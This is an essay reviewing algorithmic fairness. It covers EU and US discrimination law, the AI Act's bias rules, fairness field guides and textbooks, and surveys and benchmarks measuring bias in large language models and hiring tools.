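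Advocate General Kokott's opinion in *YS v NK* is harder to fit into the division. A cut to large pensions affected mostly men, because men had earned more. She reasoned that the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes. Her reasoning supports the view that EU law is concerned with structural inequality, and it does little to help companies defend models that disadvantage a group that is already behind. But a company could also cite it to argue that a model needs only a light justification if it leaves an existing gap unchanged.

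### Algorithms that discriminate directly

Wachter and colleagues expected direct discrimination to be rare in automated systems, because companies seldom feed protected characteristics into them. The legal scholars Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, writing with Reuben Binns, think that courts should find direct discrimination more often. Weerts and colleagues illustrate part of that argument with a tool that Amazon developed to rank job applicants. The tool was trained on data about the company's mostly male hires, and it marked down résumés that mentioned a women's chess team or a women's college.

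The tool did not use sex as an input, so a court might treat the case as indirect discrimination. Amazon could then defend it by showing that its predictions were accurate. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors doubt that attending a women's college is a neutral criterion in the first place. In *Dekker*, the Court treated discrimination because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, because the two are inseparable. If the same reasoning covers women's colleges, accuracy is no defence. (Amazon says it never used the tool to make decisions.)

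It is uncertain how far a court would take this argument. In *Jyske Finans*, a lender demanded extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU, and the Court found no inseparable link between country of birth and ethnic origin. Most proxies in a credit model, such as postcode or time at the same address, are weaker than country of birth. The argument therefore seems strongest for features that only one group can have, and weakest for the combinations of many small correlations that make machine learning useful.

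A model that uses nationality as an explicit input may still not be found to discriminate directly. The Dutch tax administration used a model to look for fraud in childcare benefits, with Dutch citizenship as one of the risk factors. It falsely accused many parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory, but reasoned as if the discrimination were indirect. It pointed out that the administration could have checked whether an applicant had the right to live in the Netherlands, which was the relevant condition for the benefit.

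Poor software performance can also count as a disadvantage. A Dutch student complained that the face-recognition check in her university's exam software often failed to detect her, apparently because of her dark skin. In an interim judgment in 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that her experience and published research on such software were enough to shift the burden of proof to the university. She did not have to provide the program's error rates, which a student would have had little chance of getting.

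Weerts and colleagues conclude that developers cannot establish whether a system is lawful by answering a series of questions, as in a decision tree. Even the Court is inconsistent about where direct discrimination ends and which groups to compare. Weerts and colleagues want developers to explain why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right instead of asking what value a metric should have. Their account describes the case law well but offers little help to a company that has to release a model next month. Wachter and colleagues' statistic is more useful there, provided that the company uses it to flag possible discrimination and not to decide whether the model is lawful.

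### What the AI Act requires on bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring, education and credit. Under Article 10, companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market must examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases.

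Article 10 contains no fairness metric and no maximum gap between groups. A provider could check for demographic parity, equalized odds or something else, and would have to consult non-discrimination law to find out which biases lead to prohibited discrimination. The provider then faces the uncertainty that Wachter et al. and Weerts et al. describe. Technical standards, which European bodies are still preparing, may narrow the choice.

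These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The non-discrimination directives apply to all of these systems in the meantime.

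The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive data. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use these data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

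The permission applies only if the data are strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice. The company must secure the data, control who sees them and give no other party access. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's two data protection bodies recommended keeping the test of strict necessity and clearly limiting the scope, and the final text keeps that test.

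Article 4a does not require organizations outside the original permission to look for bias. A bank that uses another company's credit model may therefore choose whether to check it for ethnic disparities. The safeguards could also limit the standard evidence that Wachter and colleagues hope companies will produce for the courts. If an applicant sues two years after a refusal, the bank may have properly deleted the data needed to calculate conditional demographic disparity by ethnic origin. The bank could keep the results of its own test, but the applicant could not repeat the calculation with a different choice of R.

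## From 2022: guides and textbooks that combine mathematics, philosophy and law

A bank that tests its credit model for ethnic disparities has to pick a metric, defend its choice and stay within the law. Carey and Wu posted their field guide in January 2022 (revised that March) to help practitioners do all three at once. In it, they try to supply what they found missing from earlier surveys.

### What the field guide contains

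The core of the guide is a table of 14 group metrics. For each, Carey and Wu give a formula, a philosophical ideal and the closest of the three statistical families. They class metrics related to independence and separation as Rawlsian and those related to sufficiency as luck-egalitarian, mostly by repeating or extending the proofs of Heidari and colleagues.

One table row lists predictive parity as comparing positive predictive values, belonging to sufficiency and resting on luck egalitarianism. The row omits the assumption that connects predictive parity to luck egalitarianism, namely that people deserve whatever the model predicts for them. Carey and Wu state this assumption in a proof but do not discuss when it would be reasonable.

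They explain the ideals more fully than the surveys they criticize do. Formal equality of opportunity, for example, has what they call a Before problem and an After problem. Before a competition, privileged people have better chances to build qualifications. Afterwards, the winners use the prize to gain more, so an early advantage keeps growing.

The legal section covers disparate impact, disparate treatment, anticlassification, antisubordination and procedural fairness under US law. It leaves out the last step of a disparate-impact case, which concerns less discriminatory alternatives and matters most to developers. Carey and Wu also write that in US employment law a "legitimate aim" can justify a disparity, but that phrase belongs to the European test.

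The guide's causal definitions are its main technical advantage over the surveys. Take the earlier example in which working hours explain the whole gap between the lender's approval rates of 50 and 20 percent, and suppose that a person's group affects the decision only through those hours. The definitions then divide up the gap in approvals as follows:

- The total causal effect is P(Ŷ = 1 with G set to A) − P(Ŷ = 1 with G set to B), which is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points.
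- The natural direct effect is the change from switching people from B to A while they keep the working hours they would have had in B. Here it is zero.
- The natural indirect effect is the change from leaving people in B but giving them the hours they would have had in A. Here it is the full 30 points.

If group membership also affected the decision through an applicant's neighbourhood, the indirect effect would combine that route with the one through working hours. A path-specific effect separates them, so an analyst could accept the effect through working hours and object to the effect through neighbourhood.

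Someone still has to decide which routes are acceptable, and the guide's legal material is of little help with that decision. Carey and Wu compare path-specific effects to causation in criminal law, where an unforeseeable event can break the chain between an attacker's act and a victim's death. They choose criminal law because they find it the most intuitive example, but note that discrimination law uses a different idea of cause. A lender could wrongly conclude from the comparison that working hours break the chain between group and refusal. In *Griggs*, Duke Power lost even though race affected access to the better jobs through a diploma rule.

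### Errors in the guide

Carey and Wu illustrate the four-fifths rule with *Griggs*, giving promotion rates of 6 percent for Black employees and 58 percent for white ones. In the Supreme Court's opinion, those numbers are pass rates on a set of tests in a different case. Duke Power had only 14 Black employees at the power station, so 6 percent of them would have been less than one person. The right figures for the diploma rule, which Carey and Wu describe, are the census rates of 12 and 34 percent. These also fail the four-fifths rule, so the mistake does not change the conclusion.

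Other errors could change a developer's result. In the guide's formula for disparate impact, S = 0 is the group that is not marginalized and S = 1 is the marginalized group:

P(Ŷ = 1 given S = 0) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 given S = 1) ≥ 0.8

This ratio is inverted. If group B is the marginalized group, the lender's ratio is 50/20 = 2.5 and it passes easily, although its selection ratio under the four-fifths rule is 0.4. The lender passes by a wider margin when it approves fewer people in group B. Carey and Wu calculate the ratio correctly in their *Griggs* example, so a careful reader could notice the error.

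Three of their classifications or definitions are also wrong:

- They define overall accuracy equality in words as equal accuracy across groups, but the formula requires equal true positive and true negative rates, which is equalized odds. They then place the metric under independence. A perfect model is equally accurate for both groups and still approves 50 percent of one and 20 percent of the other.
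- They say treatment equality, an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, agrees exactly with separation. The lender has a ratio of 1 in both groups but false positive rates of 20 and 5 percent.
- In stating the two moral conditions, they describe *d* as a person's "circumstance". It stands for what the person deserves, which is nearly the opposite, since circumstances are the things for which nobody is responsible. The proofs that follow use the right meaning.

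Carey and Wu's confusion of predictive parity with equal true positive rates, mentioned earlier, does not extend to their formula, which is correct.

Carey and Wu later divided the material between two journal articles. The one on statistical metrics repeats the *Griggs* figures, the sentence about predictive parity and the inverted ratio. The other, *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022), concentrates on causal metrics and adds a primer for beginners. It also strengthens the complaint about earlier surveys, saying that they often have only "sparse discussion" of philosophy and law or omit it altogether. "Sparse" fairly describes both surveys, but neither omits the subjects completely.

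These mistakes make the guide less useful as a replacement for the technical surveys, whose mathematics Carey and Wu had praised. It works better as an index of the moral and legal questions a developer should ask about a metric. The developer would need other works for the formulas, law outside the United States and methods of reducing bias.

### The finished textbook

The textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan is a much larger work. The print edition came out in December 2023, according to the distributor's page, and has nine chapters.

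| Chapter | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | How social conditions enter data and models, and how decisions feed back into society |
| 2. When is automated decision making legitimate? | Reasons to object to an automated decision, before any comparison of groups |
| 3. Classification | Independence, separation, sufficiency and the conflicts between them |
| 4. Relative notions of fairness | Why discrimination is wrong, and what equality of opportunity requires |
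| 5. Causality | Causal models and counterfactual tests |
| 6. Understanding United States anti-discrimination law | The history, doctrines and limits of the law |
| 7. Testing discrimination in practice | Experiments and audits, for people and for algorithms |
| 8. A broader view of discrimination | Discrimination by social structures and organizations, and ways to change them |
| 9. Datasets | How researchers build and use data sets, and the harm this can do |

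In the chapter on legitimacy, Barocas and colleagues compare machine learning with bureaucracy rather than with one official's judgement. Institutions adopted formal rules partly to stop officials from deciding arbitrarily, so an automated rule should give people at least that protection. A model can fail to do so if it predicts something other than the institution's real goal, leaves out relevant information such as an applicant's new job, or relies on traits that people cannot change, which leaves them no way to get a different answer. A lender could make all of these mistakes equally often in groups A and B, so comparing the groups would not reveal them.

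The fourth chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*, begins with the question of why some group differences matter more than others. An employer who rejects left-handed people is being irrational. If every employer, school and bank did the same, handedness would determine people's position in society, as race and sex have done, and it would deserve similar concern.

The chapter then gives six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. Discrimination may rely on irrelevant traits, generalize too crudely, express prejudice, demean people, penalize them for things they cannot control, or compound an earlier injustice. No single account covers every case. People can change their religion, for example, so lack of control does not explain why religious discrimination is wrong, though prejudice or disrespect might.

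Most of the chapter concerns three views of equality of opportunity.

| View | What it requires | Who pays | Nearest statistical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | People with similar qualifications now have similar chances | No one | Individual fairness |
| Middle | Decision-makers discount differences that past injustice caused | The decision-maker, who may pass on the cost | Various, including equal error rates |
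| Broad | People of equal ability and ambition can realize their potential equally well | Taxpayers | Demographic parity |

The column on cost covers something that formal metrics leave out. On the broad view, a government might fund poorer schools so that their pupils can compete later. On the middle view, a university admits some of those pupils despite lower marks and pays for extra teaching. Taken to its conclusion, the middle view could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it. It seems more reasonable for an employer who can train people on the job, or for an insurer setting a price for someone with an expensive illness.

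The narrow view has a different weakness because it requires employers to treat similar people alike without defining what makes them similar. An employer who wants staff willing to accept low pay could satisfy this view by treating all such applicants alike.

The chapter discusses equal error rates most carefully and calls them the hardest criterion to connect rigorously to a moral idea. The argument for them assumes that differences in ability and ambition cancel out between large groups. Unequal base rates then suggest that people's circumstances have held one group back. If a model also wrongly refuses a larger share of that group's qualified members, it may prolong the disadvantage. Wrongful refusals matter more in this argument than wrongful approvals, so the lender does fairly well by this standard because it refuses 20 percent of creditworthy applicants in both groups.

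The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which a critic could reject. Even for those who accept it, unequal error rates are only a reason to investigate. If members of one group hold less secure jobs and default when they unexpectedly lose them, for example, more data would not help the lender predict those defaults. The chapter suggests that if measures such as collecting more data cannot close a large gap, the institution may need to stop using predictions for the decision.

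It also points out that the statistical criteria do not depend on how many people apply. If the lender discouraged half of group B's applicants at random, it would approve 10 of 50 people instead of 20 of 100. Every rate would stay the same, but group B would get half as many loans.

The textbook concludes that none of the statistical criteria has strong moral foundations. This is a problem for Carey and Wu's project, because the textbook supplies the philosophy they wanted but finds it only loosely connected to the metrics. The two works also group the metrics differently. Carey and Wu put demographic parity and equalized odds under the same Rawlsian ideal, while the textbook links demographic parity to the broad view and equalized odds to the narrow and middle views. Carey and Wu match metrics to ideals exactly by stipulating what people deserve, which the textbook leaves open.

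The textbook chapter also treats the proofs that metrics conflict as evidence of moral dilemmas. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) had given a similar reading in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trace the conflict to two ideas of a fair contest, one forward-facing and one backward-facing, which diverge when people have not had fair life chances. Hedden's coin example suggests a limit to both readings, because his predictor fails most of the metrics even though no one in either room has suffered an injustice.

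### The textbook on the law

*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes both what the law forbids and what it takes to bring a case. Victims often do not know that an employer has discriminated against them, and those who find out may face legal costs, tight deadlines and retaliation. The third step of a disparate-impact case is especially hard for them because they know much less about the business than the employer does. According to figures the chapter cites from the legal scholar Katie Eyer, only 4 of every 100 discrimination plaintiffs who litigate to a conclusion win anything. This figure excludes people who settle, whose claims may be stronger.

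The chapter also connects the law to the textbook's account of causality. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that discrimination based on sexual orientation is a form of sex discrimination. It reasoned by imagining that the employee's sex changed and everything else stayed the same. The chapter supports the result but warns that this narrow idea of cause could hurt civil rights in other cases. For example, the car insurer described earlier would pass such a test even though it overcharges members of one race.

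They think developers should do more than comply with the law. Courts generally give employers and lenders much freedom to pursue their own goals, and a lawsuit can seldom correct a disadvantage that built up over generations. The law has still had some effect. After Congress extended Title VII to more employers in 1972, Black employment rose more in industries and regions where a greater share of firms was newly covered.

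The chapter has a small error about *Griggs*. It says Duke Power introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day Title VII took effect, but the tests that began that day were for new employees. Its account of the agencies is also dated, because it describes employers as relying widely on the 1978 guidelines, which the EEOC now plans to withdraw. But the chapter warns that a statute's force depends heavily on the agency that enforces it, and recent events support this. Its account of liability under the statutes is less dated. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, maintains in *When Machines Discriminate* that disparate-impact liability "remains the law" although the federal government has abandoned the doctrine.

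### Was the criticism of the draft fair?

Carey and Wu's criticism of the textbook was largely fair on law. They made it in January 2022, when readers had only an online draft. The law chapter mentions that the Supreme Court reversed *Roe v. Wade*, in June 2022, while the chapter was being written. The chapter on relative notions of fairness cites several works from 2022, so the 2019 draft cannot have contained it in its present form either.

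The criticism was less fair about philosophy. The draft did more than explain formulas, and Carey and Wu took some of their own objections to demographic parity from it, such as the point that an employer could satisfy this measure while choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. The draft was also unfinished, so its missing chapter is weaker evidence of neglect than the same gap would be in a completed survey.

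The criticism does not hold for the published book. A fairer complaint would be that its range is limited. Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on US law and Western moral thought, and that they don't directly explain how to make fair decisions. They published the chapter on methods for reducing unfairness only online. They also tell readers that they can skip the law chapter at first, so a student on a short course might never read it.

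### Other attempts to combine the disciplines

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth take a different approach in an earlier popular book, *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019). They want to build values such as privacy and fairness into algorithms as precise constraints. For fairness, they plot the best available combinations of accuracy and equality on a curve and leave society to choose a point on it. The curve shows how much accuracy or equality each choice gives up. But the moral argument then starts only after someone has chosen the metric, although much of the disagreement is about that choice.

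In 2023, Alessandro Fabris and colleagues, who include legal scholars, first posted a survey of hiring algorithms that covers the systems in use, sources of bias, metrics, methods of reducing bias, data sets and the law. Keeping to one sector helps because the same laws and similar mistakes come up throughout, and a false negative always means that the employer passed over a suitable candidate. The drawback is that a lender, for example, would have to redo much of the analysis.

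In 2024, José Alvarez and colleagues reviewed policy advice on bias. They organize their recommendations into a legal layer, centred on the European Union, and a layer for understanding, reducing and accounting for bias. The layers make it easy to assign work to lawyers and engineers, but some questions belong to both, such as whether a developer may compare only people with the same working hours.

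### Following demographic parity through all three disciplines

A work can cover mathematics, philosophy and law without connecting them. Readers can check whether a work connects them by following one metric from its formula to its moral justification and then to its legal status.

For demographic parity, Carey and Wu give the formula for equal selection rates, a proof that the metric is Rawlsian and a link to disparate impact. They do not mention that the moral and legal parts conflict. The proof assumes that all applicants are equally deserving. Under the law, an employer can defend unequal selection rates by showing that a requirement relates to the job, which only makes sense if some applicants are better qualified than others.

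Their journal article on statistical metrics contains another conflict. It classifies demographic parity under anticlassification, on the grounds that the decisions end up independent of group, but equalizing selection rates across groups may require a lower cut-off for one group, which anticlassification forbids.

The textbook does better by giving both the formula, in the third chapter, and a moral argument with its weaknesses, in *Relative notions of fairness*. The argument is that people within a group differ in ability and ambition, but these differences should average out across large groups, so benefits should too. However, equal rates now may not lead to equal wealth later, and groups may not value the same thing equally. For example, an advertisement for a payday loan may prey on poorer people.

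The law chapter then links disparate impact to the middle view, while demographic parity belongs with the broad view. This explains why the law treats unequal selection rates as a reason to question the lender but does not require equal rates. Under the middle view, a decision-maker should bear some of the burden of past injustice, and the business justification limits that burden.

The textbook also suggests ways for developers to put the middle view into practice, such as predicting a different outcome or looking for an equally accurate model with smaller disparities. A plaintiff needs much the same evidence of an alternative at the third step of a disparate-impact case. Readers have to make this connection themselves, because the moral chapter deliberately avoids legal terms and the law chapter comes two chapters later.

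## From 2023: surveys of fairness in language models

The metrics in the textbook and the guides mostly assume that a model makes one decision about each person and that someone can check that decision against a true outcome. These assumptions often don't hold for a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A bank could use one to screen loan applicants, but also to draft refusal letters, translate complaints and answer questions about mortgages. Text like this can't be counted as a true or false positive, and it can insult or stereotype a group even when nobody is refused a loan.

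### What 146 papers meant by "bias"

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language models, had measured "bias" for years before chatbots became popular. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 NLP papers on bias, all the ones they knew of that dealt with written text. They recorded why each paper treated bias as a problem and what it measured or tried to reduce. They distinguished allocational harms, such as distributing loans or jobs unfairly, from representational harms, such as demeaning a group or ignoring that it exists.

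| Concern | Papers that gave it as a reason | Papers whose methods addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and a group's typical language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or missing | 23 | 0 |

Some papers appear in several rows, and the table leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks. The mismatch is largest in the top row, where 30 papers warned about unfair allocation, often with a hypothetical biased résumé filter as the example, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

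Thirty-two percent of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for their work and often treated bias as a cause of poor performance. Blodgett and colleagues counted a paper as giving a moral reason even if it said only that a model should not base predictions on words such as "gay" or "black".

They also found researchers using "racial bias" for different problems. Some meant that a model associated African-American names with unpleasant words, and others that a filter rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The associations with names affect how a model represents Black people, while the filter can silence Black writers, and fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other.

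These findings support Carey and Wu's general complaint about the field, but not their focus on surveys. Blodgett and colleagues found that surveys and frameworks often did better than other papers at naming who was harmed. They also recommend different outside reading from Carey and Wu, mainly work in sociolinguistics, anthropology and social psychology on how language keeps some groups above others.

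### A survey of harms, metrics and methods

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) follows much of this advice. It lists seven representational harms: derogatory language, stereotyping, toxicity, erasure, misrepresentation, exclusionary norms and worse performance for some groups. The phrase "both genders" is an example of an exclusionary norm because it leaves out non-binary people. The survey also lists two allocational harms, direct and indirect discrimination.

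They then offer five conditions that a fair language model might meet.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Removing every mention of a group from the input does not change the output |
| Invariance | Replacing one group with another in the input does not change the output |
| Equal social group associations | A neutral word, such as "engineer", is equally likely to accompany each group |
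| Equal neutral associations | Words for different groups are equally likely in a neutral sentence |
| Replicated distributions | A neutral word accompanies each group as often as it does in a chosen reference text |

The conditions can conflict. For example, if "engineer" makes up four in every 1,000 words near "he" in the reference text and one in every 1,000 near "she", a model would preserve that difference under replicated distributions but remove it under equal social group associations. Mehrabi and colleagues had raised the same problem with image searches for chief executives and did not resolve it. Gallegos and colleagues say that no single condition suits every use, but offer no method for choosing one. They also point out that the older metrics still work when a language model sorts people into categories. A bank that uses a language model to approve loans, for instance, can still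 calculate equalized odds.

The rest of the survey groups metrics by whether they use the model's embeddings, its probabilities or the text it generates. It divides data sets into those with sentences that differ only in the group they mention and those with prompts for the model to complete or answer. It sorts methods for reducing bias into four stages: the usual pre-, in- and post-processing, and "intra-processing", which changes how a trained model generates text.

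### One metric of each kind

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. The Word Embedding Association Test compares these lists using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. For example, an analyst might use it to test whether a model associates men with careers and women with family.

| Word | Average similarity to career words | Average similarity to family words | Difference |
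|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| man | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| she | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| woman | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The differences average 0.25 for the masculine words and −0.15 for the feminine ones, a gap of 0.40. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all four differences, about 0.21, gives an effect size of 1.9, where zero would mean no association.

Such a result may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in use. Gallegos and colleagues cite a study by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and others that found no reliable correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in applications. Modern language models also represent a word differently in each sentence, so researchers have had to adapt the test to whole sentences.

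The CrowS-Pairs score uses probabilities instead. Its data set has 1,508 pairs of sentences, such as "My mom spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving" and the same sentence with "dad". The program hides each shared word in turn, asks the model how probable that word is given the rest of the sentence, and adds up the logarithms:

score = sum of log P(shared word, given all the other words)

Suppose the versions differ only in the probability of "cooking", which is 10 percent with "mom" and 5 percent with "dad". The "mom" sentence then scores higher, so the pair counts as a preference for the stereotype. With an ideal model, the stereotypical sentence scores higher in half of all pairs.

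A model can meet that target and still be seriously biased. If half the pairs concerned women and half concerned men, a model that preferred every stereotype about women and none about men would score a perfect 50 percent. The score also doesn't reflect the size of each preference, so a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one.

Metrics based on generated text come closest to what users see. The co-occurrence bias score for a word w is:

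log [P(w near masculine words) ÷ P(w near feminine words)]

If "brilliant" makes up four in every 1,000 words near masculine terms and two in every 1,000 near feminine ones, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the rates are equal, the score is zero. The score is based only on word counts, so a sentence that condemns a stereotype can raise it as much as one that repeats the stereotype.

Other metrics use a second model to rate the text for toxicity. One common measure is the chance that at least one of 25 completions is toxic. If each completion independently has a 3 percent chance of being toxic, this measure is 53 percent, so a reader has to know which figure a company is reporting. The rating model may also be biased, since toxicity detectors disproportionately flag African-American English. Gallegos and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report their prompts and settings, to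 name the harm they are measuring, and not to rely on embeddings or probabilities alone.

Reducing bias carries similar risks. Researchers have found that methods for reducing toxicity can also stop a model from writing in minority dialects. Developers can block offensive words while the model writes, or use another program to change "he" to "they" afterwards. Other methods change the model during training, but too few studies compare these for the survey to identify the best one.

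### Law and philosophy in the newer surveys

Gallegos and colleagues discuss power and social hierarchy more than the older surveys do, but they do not explain any moral theory. They cite mostly technical papers, along with work in linguistics, social psychology and criticism of technology, but neither Rawls nor Binns. They acknowledge that their survey takes a "technical solutionist perspective" and that they organized it by how methods work instead of by the harm at stake.

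The survey's coverage of law is little more than a list of the groups that US federal law protects and the two kinds of discrimination. The survey defines indirect discrimination as "disparate treatment" that occurs despite apparently neutral rules, but the US legal term for this is disparate impact. The definition omits justification, so a reader could think that any disadvantage caused by a proxy is unlawful. Mehrabi and colleagues had made the opposite mistake when they called every "explainable" gap legal.

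Other surveys differ mainly in how they sort the technical material. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same three kinds of metric. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) sorts definitions by model architecture and illustrates each with an experiment. Sorting by architecture helps an engineer find a metric that will run on a particular model, but it doesn't help them decide which harm matters.

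*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (February 2026) follows the familiar order of definitions, measurement and mitigation, and extends it to image generators and models that handle both text and images. Some surveys have become more specialized, such as *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a single application.

*Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, a rapid review from April 2026, covers agents, which are language models that carry out tasks and may work in teams. It found that researchers in this area mean different things by fairness. Nine of its sources aim to reduce bias, for example against groups defined by gender, race, religion or disability. Another four deal with how agents influence one another, as when agents in a debate converge on one political view and reinforce a prejudice. Some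 of this work asks whether responsibility and influence are spread fairly among the agents themselves. This differs greatly from procedural fairness in law, which protects the person a decision affects.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) review the established definitions of fairness and conclude that a general-purpose language model cannot satisfy any of them across all its uses. They argue that better measurement will not solve the main problem.

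Fairness through unawareness fails because information about people appears throughout ordinary text. One example is a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time in South America. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the reason her trip was easy. Models can also predict an author's age, sex and location from other clues.

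Fairness to the people who supply information is difficult for a different reason. A search engine can give San Francisco's coffee shops equal exposure. But if someone asks how to roast coffee beans, a language model can answer from several websites without sending a visitor to any of them, in which case their exposure is equal only because it is zero for all of them.

Their central argument is that individual fairness needs a measure of who is similar to whom, and no single measure could suit all of a model's uses, such as lending, medicine and email. A developer might want a model to ignore sex when it assesses a loan, but a doctor may need it to consider sex or pregnancy. Removing this information everywhere would make the model worse at medicine.

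Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Tosca Lechner and others that no non-trivial model can be fair on every possible population. For example, a fixed rule that approves some applicants and refuses others would violate demographic parity in a town where nearly everyone it approves belongs to group A and nearly everyone it refuses belongs to group B. Only a rule that gives everyone the same answer would satisfy demographic parity in every population.

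They also rely on work by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showing that a system can be unfair even if each of its components is fair. Suppose an employer hires people who pass two tests, and 50 of the 100 applicants in each group pass each test. Each test satisfies demographic parity, but the employer hires 50 people from group A, where the same people pass both tests, and only 20 from group B, where most people who pass one test fail the other.

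Experiments with agents suggest that this happens in practice. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) simulated 12 teams of language models on the Adult income data and eight on the German credit data, and measured the gap in accuracy between groups. In one team, none of the three models had a gap above 11.5 percentage points on its own, but the team's gap was more than 13. Both data sets have the flaws described earlier, so the effect may differ in size in real decisions. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) still reported that little was known about whether interaction between agents makes a system more or less fair.

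Anthis and colleagues prove less than their paper's title suggests. The mathematical results they cite come from other researchers, and Anthis and colleagues say they did not develop their own claims mathematically. They also overstate an older result when they write that conflicting group metrics cannot hold at the same time "even to an approximation". How close a model can come to satisfying these metrics together depends on its accuracy and on the base rates.

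Anthis and colleagues do establish that no developer can certify a language model as fair for every purpose, because the right metric changes with the purpose. A hospital can still test the same model for one task on its own patients. They recommend this kind of evaluation and want developers to share data on how people use their models. They mention Binns once and say little about discrimination law, although both would help a hospital decide what to test.

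### Testing whether a model can tell groups apart

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests of language models, known as benchmarks, and found that 32 give higher scores to models that treat every group identically. They argue that identical treatment is sometimes a mistake. For instance, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

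Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four benchmarks test facts, including US law and each group's share of an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as which of two insults does more harm, and users can leave out any of these benchmarks whose values they reject.

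An author with legal training drew the legal questions from case law, using 66 situations for each half. One question describes a clothing store that bans headwear and asks which item it could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, and a model that treats the two items alike is wrong, because Title VII requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

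Two scores summarize the results:

- Difference awareness = A ÷ 1,000, where A is the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction.
- Contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + F), where F is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike.

A model that picks the right group in 600 of the questions that have one, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the questions that don't, scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. Both scores are necessary because a model that always picked the right group when there was one, but also picked a group in every other question, would have perfect difference awareness and a contextual awareness of only 0.5.

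Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased nearly always lowered its difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to also make them where they should not.

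Those models are now two years old, so their scores do not describe current models. But the criticism of the older benchmarks does not depend on the scores, since a model can still pass many of those tests by never mentioning a difference.

This work uses more law than the surveys do, and the law changes what it measures. This is some evidence for Carey and Wu's most ambitious claim, that legal knowledge improves technical work, although a better test does not by itself make a product fairer. The philosophy is less developed. Wang and colleagues quote Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged, but Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions, and it does not settle who may wear a war bonnet to a costume party. The legal answers reflect US law at the end of 2024 and will need updating.

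### Hiring decisions in 2026

The older metrics fit better when models screen job applicants, because the models then score or rank people. Researchers usually test these models as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers, by changing the name on otherwise equivalent résumés. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method to test for racial bias in 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the frontier models of mid-2026, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model. They found that the direction of the bias had reversed between generations of models. Only one model favoured names typical of white people, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured names typical of Black people tended to favour women's names.

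Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so an employer cannot treat the reversal as a correction. White firefighters were among the plaintiffs who won in *Ricci*. An employer that checked an older model for bias against Black applicants would need to test its replacement for bias against both Black and white applicants.

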